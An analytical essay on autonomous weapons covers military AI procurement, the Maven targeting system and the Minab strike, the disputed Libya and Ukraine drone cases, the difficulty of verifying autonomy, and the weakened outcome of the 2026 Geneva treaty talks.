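Bruce Jette, the Army's acquisitions chief, was in more of a hurry than many startups. Field (2019), in *Top US Army official*, reported on his plan for a tank turret that would find and shoot targets by itself. Jette wanted to build the whole system first and then add an interface for "any safety concerns," because he expected endless trouble if engineers built the functions separately and joined them later. That may be sound engineering if the Army adds the interface before it uses the turret in war. But the turret would work without the interface, and a desperate commander might not wait for it.

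Officers seem to want some weapons they don't trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, surveyed officers at two US war colleges, who rated various uses of AI from one to five. Where machines made battlefield decisions under machine oversight, support was significantly higher than trust. Lushenko calls this a serious problem and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of war they dislike. The gap could also be sensible, since an officer may support developing a doubtful weapon to find out whether it works. The survey used a convenience sample. It also didn't measure where the officers' views came from, so it can't rule out that company marketing had reached them. Trust was higher among officers who believed that rivals' AI would force the United States to follow.

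*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports another experiment at the same colleges, also from October 2023, in which officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when it was more precise and came with human control and international oversight. Scharre, in *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare*, says that troops won't use technology they don't trust. A company that wants repeat orders might therefore do well to sell weapons with better controls.

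Settling this question would require comparing weapons from venture-backed companies with similar ones from older contractors to see which are more autonomous and which fail more often in tests. Neither Yeung nor Schwarz makes this comparison, but three cases give some idea of who has been pushing whom towards autonomy.

### Replicator

Officials conceived Replicator, although its promise of thousands of cheap autonomous systems in two years sounds like a startup's timetable. Two of them, Hicks and Sherman, say the main reason was to deter China. Officials did listen to industry. At a meeting in California in April 2022, Hicks noticed that companies and young officers were no longer raising new problems, only old ones that nobody had fixed. Her staff had identified more than 40 barriers to innovation.

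Replicator did not meet its target on time, even though the Pentagon's second-highest official backed it and industry was eager to sell, so it is hard to believe that money alone sets the pace. Hicks and Sherman instead emphasize that the effort continued after they left. In December 2025 the head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific said of it, "It's alive." Presidents of both parties have wanted these weapons, which suggests that government demand matters at least as much as lobbying.

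### Maven and the school in Minab

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software search drone video for Islamic State fighters. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018, and Google let its contract lapse. The work continued with other companies, including Palantir, whose Maven Smart System now recommends targets across the US military. People still decide whether to attack, so the system isn't an autonomous weapon, but it can determine how quickly they have to decide.

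The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its 2026 war on Iran and used AI to help choose priorities, according to Scharre. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 of them in 24 hours. Even at that rate, about one every 86 seconds, seven people working around the clock could have reviewed each target for about ten minutes. Whether the checks were careful depends on how many people did them and what information they had.

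One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. US officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Old intelligence would mislead a human planner as well as a machine, so Palantir could be right. If the officials are right about over-reliance, humans were still formally in charge of the strike, and a rule against autonomous weapons wouldn't have prevented it.

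### Anthropic says no

In early 2026 the pressure towards autonomy came from the customer, the Pentagon. It wanted permission to use AI companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, according to an open letter that Yeung quotes, and Anthropic refused. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred at OpenAI signed the letter, which asked their leaders to refuse too. Political Bytes' *Top AI companies agree to work with Pentagon on secret data* (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk and shut it out of contracts open to its competitors. Anthropic's legal challenge was still pending at the time.

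This doesn't fit easily with the idea that growth investors drive companies towards autonomous killing, since Anthropic had plenty of growth investors. Nor was Anthropic opposed to all military work. Yeung lists it among the companies that worked on Maven, and The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role, if any, its model Claude had played in the Minab strike.

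The best evidence for Yeung's side comes from the other companies. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that seven of them, including Google and OpenAI, had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks. Google had dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons the year before. A company that refuses can expect a rival to take the work, and the government may now penalize it too. OpenAI says its technology will not be used for autonomous weapons, but outsiders cannot check this because the companies and the Pentagon have published little about the agreements.

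## What limits do the writers want, and could anyone check them?

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's promise about autonomous weapons, and they would have much the same trouble checking a government's. Kallenborn has written in the Bulletin about two attacks, one in Libya and one in Ukraine, in which a machine may have picked the target, but nobody has established whether one did in either case.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

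In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognized government broke out of Tripoli and drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts described the pursuit in a report a year later. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage, in which the panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops and their supply convoys. The panel listed large combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2," along with other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target, steered by either an operator or its own machine vision. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

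Kallenborn was one of the first to notice the passage. The main claim of his May 2021 essay, "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly," was conditional. "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack," he wrote, it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone (quoted in WRVO, 2021).

The panel wrote that both the large drones and the autonomous weapons kept harassing the retreating troops, but it didn't establish which mode the Kargu-2's operators chose or report that an autonomous attack had killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) took the panel to imply that soldiers had probably died, and The Verge, a technology site, pointed to the panel's mention of "significant casualties." But in the passage that Rešlová reprints, those words come straight after a reference to Haftar's Pantsir air-defense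 systems, so they probably refer to lost missile launchers.

Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" the attackers used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, would say only that the Kargu-2 can be used autonomously. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fight, which makes it hard to blame any death on one weapon. Kallenborn seems to have accepted most of this. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he says that nobody knows whether an operator used the autonomous mode against people. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), he acknowledges that the head of Turkey's defense industry agency has since denied that this happened.

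Holland Michel was more cautious from the start. In *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, he said it was impossible to know whether the Libya strike had crossed a threshold. If the drones could tell many kinds of target apart, as their maker advertised, they would meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If they only locked onto something and followed it, they were closer to a heat-seeking missile. He guessed that the truth lay in between, and that the drones made mistakes constantly in such a messy setting. From this he concluded that the first armies to use such weapons would be those least bothered by errors, not the rich and cautious ones with the best technology.

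### The KUB-BLA in Ukraine

The second case dates from March 2022, less than three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, when analysts identified a crumpled drone in photographs from Ukraine as a KUB-BLA, a loitering munition made by the Russian company ZALA Aero. In *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?*, Kallenborn (2022) relied on the maker's statement that the drone could strike either at coordinates or autonomously. He also cited the Dutch peace organization Pax, which cited a defense magazine, for the claim that the drone could recognize and classify objects in real time. He concluded that "analysts appear to have spotted a killer robot on the battlefield."

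Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, checked the company's own documents. He was responding to a similar story in WIRED, not to Kallenborn, but both accounts relied on the maker's claims. In *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, he reports that ZALA's press release on image recognition described a product for farms and industry and did not mention the KUB-BLA. The 2019 announcement of the KUB-BLA listed only manual entry and an image from its sensor as sources of target coordinates. A Russian executive had compared it to an Israeli drone whose operator selects the target on a video feed. That would make the KUB-BLA similar to the drone whose pilot marks the truck on a screen and lets software steer the last stretch.

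Allen added that the company was bragging about the weapon's use in Ukraine and would hardly have kept quiet about AI targeting. This argument from silence is fairly good because arms makers have every reason to advertise autonomy. He allowed that someone could have upgraded the drone before the war. Even if the maker's claims were true, the photographs would show only that Russia had used a drone with an autonomous mode, not that anyone had switched that mode on.

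### One drone maker's account

The 2026 reports go further because they cite a man who claims to know that the machines did choose their targets. They trace back to New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, published on June 10, 2026, and to that one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose account of ten drones near Bakhmut is discussed above. He spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the Ukrainians later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck."

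The inspection is some evidence that people died, but only the people who launched the drones could say how the drones picked their targets. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), notes that Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test and that Ukraine's rules forbid using AI in the final stage of an attack. According to another Small Wars Journal article, the drone maker, Kokhanovskyy, wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. The story therefore helps his case and his business, though admitting to a test that his government officially prohibits might make him more believable. His account is still better evidence than the Libya passage, because he describes a particular mission and says which mode the drones were in. The attack may not have been the first of its kind, since *Lethal, autonomous weapons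 use in Ukraine / Halálos, autonóm fegyverhasználat Ukrajnában* mentions reports of similar strikes on vehicles in 2023.

### What a wreck can prove

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns in its introduction to the essay "If a killer robot were used, would we know?" that verification will be "extremely difficult." Kallenborn explained to The Verge that "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Inspectors can look for the halls of centrifuges a country needs to enrich uranium for bombs, but autonomy is mostly software, and on some drones it may be a single setting. Even hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim themselves.

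In his 2025 article, Kallenborn therefore wants investigators to determine after an attack whether a machine chose the target, rather than try to identify autonomous weapons at the factory. He wants governments to punish the state responsible, for instance with sanctions. Ukraine and Russia have each built more than a million drones and lose them in huge numbers, so investigators would have plenty of wreckage to study.

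Suppose investigators find one of these wrecks near the burned truck. They can identify the model from the airframe. Finding a camera and an AI chip would do little to show whether the drone chose the truck itself, because a drone also needs both to steer itself into a truck that a pilot has marked. If the memory survives, a flight log or video might show a pilot's command. If the drone had no means of receiving commands, Kallenborn would count that as strong evidence of autonomy. But someone could have sent such a drone to fixed coordinates, so investigators would also need to find software that searches for targets.

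He also thinks the absence of an AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone lacked autonomous capabilities. That inference seems too strong. The Israeli Harpy, designed in the 1980s, has no modern AI, but it circles for hours and dives on any enemy radar it detects. An inspector who looked only for AI chips would wrongly conclude that it wasn't autonomous.

The attack itself can also offer clues. A drone that reacts faster than a person could, or hundreds of drones that adapt together, would suggest that software is controlling them. A large number of drones is weaker evidence, because each may have its own pilot. In June 2025, Ukraine sent about 100 drones against Russian airbases in Operation Spider's Web, reportedly with one pilot for each, according to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026).

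Kallenborn admits that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. The drones that investigators recover may also be atypical, because a loitering munition that works blows itself up, so they will mostly find the ones that failed.

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) proposes that militaries keep secure records to prove that a person controlled each attack. Mako warns that drones flying without a data link may leave no operator log or video, which helps a government deny what it did. If a treaty required the records, failing to produce one would itself be a breach, so the burden of proof would shift to the government. But the government would have to agree to the requirement and let foreigners see records of its attacks.

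A broader ban would be easier to check. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2018) pointed out in a working paper that inspectors could readily verify a ban on all armed vehicles without crews, since most of them have no room for a crew. A ban on autonomous firing alone would be much harder to verify, because inspectors would have to tell apart drones that look the same. But the broader ban is one of the least likely to win agreement, because about 40 countries already own armed drones, by Altmann's count, and few would give them up.

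### Kallenborn's narrower limits

Kallenborn doesn't want a broad ban on autonomous weapons because, he told George Mason University, they are difficult to define. A broad definition covers the Harpy and arguably even land mines, which also attack without anyone choosing the victim. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defense of autonomous weapons published in December 2025, accuses critics of relying on an overly broad definition.

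His most modest proposal is to add drones capable of swarming to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary system in which governments report their imports and exports of major weapons. This would forbid nothing, so major powers could accept it without giving up much. Investigators can also sometimes get the kind of proof needed to check such reports. Holland Michel says that the Kargu-2s in Libya "most certainly" violated an arms embargo. The drones' presence in the country was evidence of that, whether or not they were operating autonomously.

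The word "capable" leaves a loophole, because an importer could buy ordinary drones and add the swarming software later, leaving exporters with nothing to report. A country that builds its own drones from commercial parts could also escape much of the scrutiny, because the register mainly covers trade. The register might give early warning of a large purchase, but it would give little information about who could field a swarm.

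Kallenborn has also called for treaty limits on the worst cases, and he argued for a partial ban in *Foreign Policy* in 2020. The dangers he raised with George Mason University suggest he means massive swarms and autonomous weapons that control chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most armies could do without these, so governments might well agree to limit them more easily than to ban every weapon that picks a target.

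But each of these limits is hard to write into a treaty. A limit on swarms needs a maximum size, and an army could split one large swarm into several just below it. If the limit applied only to fully autonomous swarms, inspectors would again have to examine software. A cap on armed drones launched together, whether or not they are autonomous, would be easier to observe, but it would also have covered Spider's Web. On nuclear weapons, the Bulletin has reported that Russia wants 30 Poseidons, which the magazine describes as nuclear-armed autonomous torpedoes. Russia would want a definition that excludes them, and might argue that a Poseidon only steers itself to a city that people have chosen.

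### Verbruggen's networks

Verbruggen thinks most arms-control treaties have the wrong focus because they limit individual weapons, while the harm from a swarm comes from what its members do together. Militaries already plan around networks, and she suggests that arms controllers do the same.

A rule about drones that both choose and strike targets would not have covered the swarm Israel used in Gaza in 2021, because it only scouted targets for other weapons. A rule about the network could cover every step from the first sighting to the explosion. It might also cover targeting software such as Maven, though Verbruggen doesn't say so.

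She doesn't draft a rule, and an outsider would probably struggle to check one. A rule might limit how many weapons could act on one machine's report before a person had to confirm it. An inspector would then need to know how an army's sensors, software and weapons communicate, and armies would be very reluctant to show that to a rival. Her essay is more persuasive about timing. Governments can't predict the effects of a new weapon until armies use it widely, and by then those armies depend on it. Some governments also delay because they don't yet know whether they would gain or lose from a limit.

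### Bergstrom's treaty

Of the Bulletin essays, *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty* (Bergstrom, 2019) focuses most on getting governments to agree. Bergstrom wanted a modest treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that included the major military powers, modeled on the one for blinding lasers. The United States had long resisted limits on blinding lasers because it feared they would extend to its other military lasers. In 1995 the Pentagon adopted its own limited ban, which American diplomats then used as the basis for a treaty that both supporters and opponents of a wider ban could accept.

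Bergstrom thought that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, once strengthened, could play the same part. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Diplomats might like the flexibility of that phrase, but it would make compliance hard for an inspector to judge. Mako complains that even after a 2023 revision, the directive leaves some doubt about what "appropriate" means, especially where the enemy is jamming communications. Bergstrom doesn't say how anyone would check compliance. The comparison with lasers is also weaker than it looks because, as she concedes, the two weapons differ in military value. Armies could give up blinding people without losing much, but jamming gives them a strong reason to want drones that need no pilot.

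The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed more exact limits in a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict, and those that target people. It would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. Kokhanovskyy's drones would have broken the ban on targeting people. If investigators recovered a weapon's software intact, finding that it was trained to recognize people would be a clue to a breach.

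### Would any of this bind companies?

None of these proposals would bind a company directly. Governments report to the register and sign treaties, and the sanctions Kallenborn has in mind would fall on states. A treaty can still bind companies indirectly, through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to ban private firms from doing what it forbids states to do, and to admit inspectors to commercial chemical plants. A treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, but inspectors would have to read a company's code, and the company could change it after the inspection.

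Companies can refuse certain work, as Anthropic did, and their staff and partners can press them to do so. The Bulletin's "To kill killer robots, a brief boycott" warns universities that developing autonomous weapons with a defense contractor will draw objections from AI researchers. People can put this kind of pressure on developers before any treaty exists, but it lasts only as long as they keep it up.

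### Geneva, November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), an expert group under the convention adopted a report on autonomous weapons in September that the United States and Russia had helped to weaken. In October, 50 states including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft treaty. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, says the United States largely wants to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing law.

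A review conference that began in Geneva on November 16 had to make the decision. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In an account on a site run by the pro-treaty group Lex International, Løvold describes how the text was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions," which was no longer required to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to that wording as well. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

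States will now "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and may decide that it carries no legal obligations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she granted that the glass might be half empty. The outcome looks worse for Bergstrom's plan. She hoped American support would put pressure on Russia, but the United States was still resisting, and if Løvold's account is right, Russia would have blocked even a much weaker text than she wanted.

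China's role is less clear. Mako groups it with the United States and Russia as powers that tend to resist binding rules, but neither Løvold nor ABC News names it among the countries that weakened the November text.

Løvold concludes that states which want a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere, as campaigners did with land mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, though Bergstrom thinks the treaties created a powerful stigma. In 2019 she rejected this route for autonomous weapons because she expected only the most advanced militaries to use them for some time. That assumption looks weaker now. If the reports are right, such weapons have been used in a Libyan civil war and tested by Ukrainian forces, so a treaty without the great powers could cover more of the likely users than she expected. It could also bind arms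 makers in France, Germany and Italy if those countries joined and changed their laws. Palantir and Anduril would remain under American law, though they might lose customers in the countries that signed.
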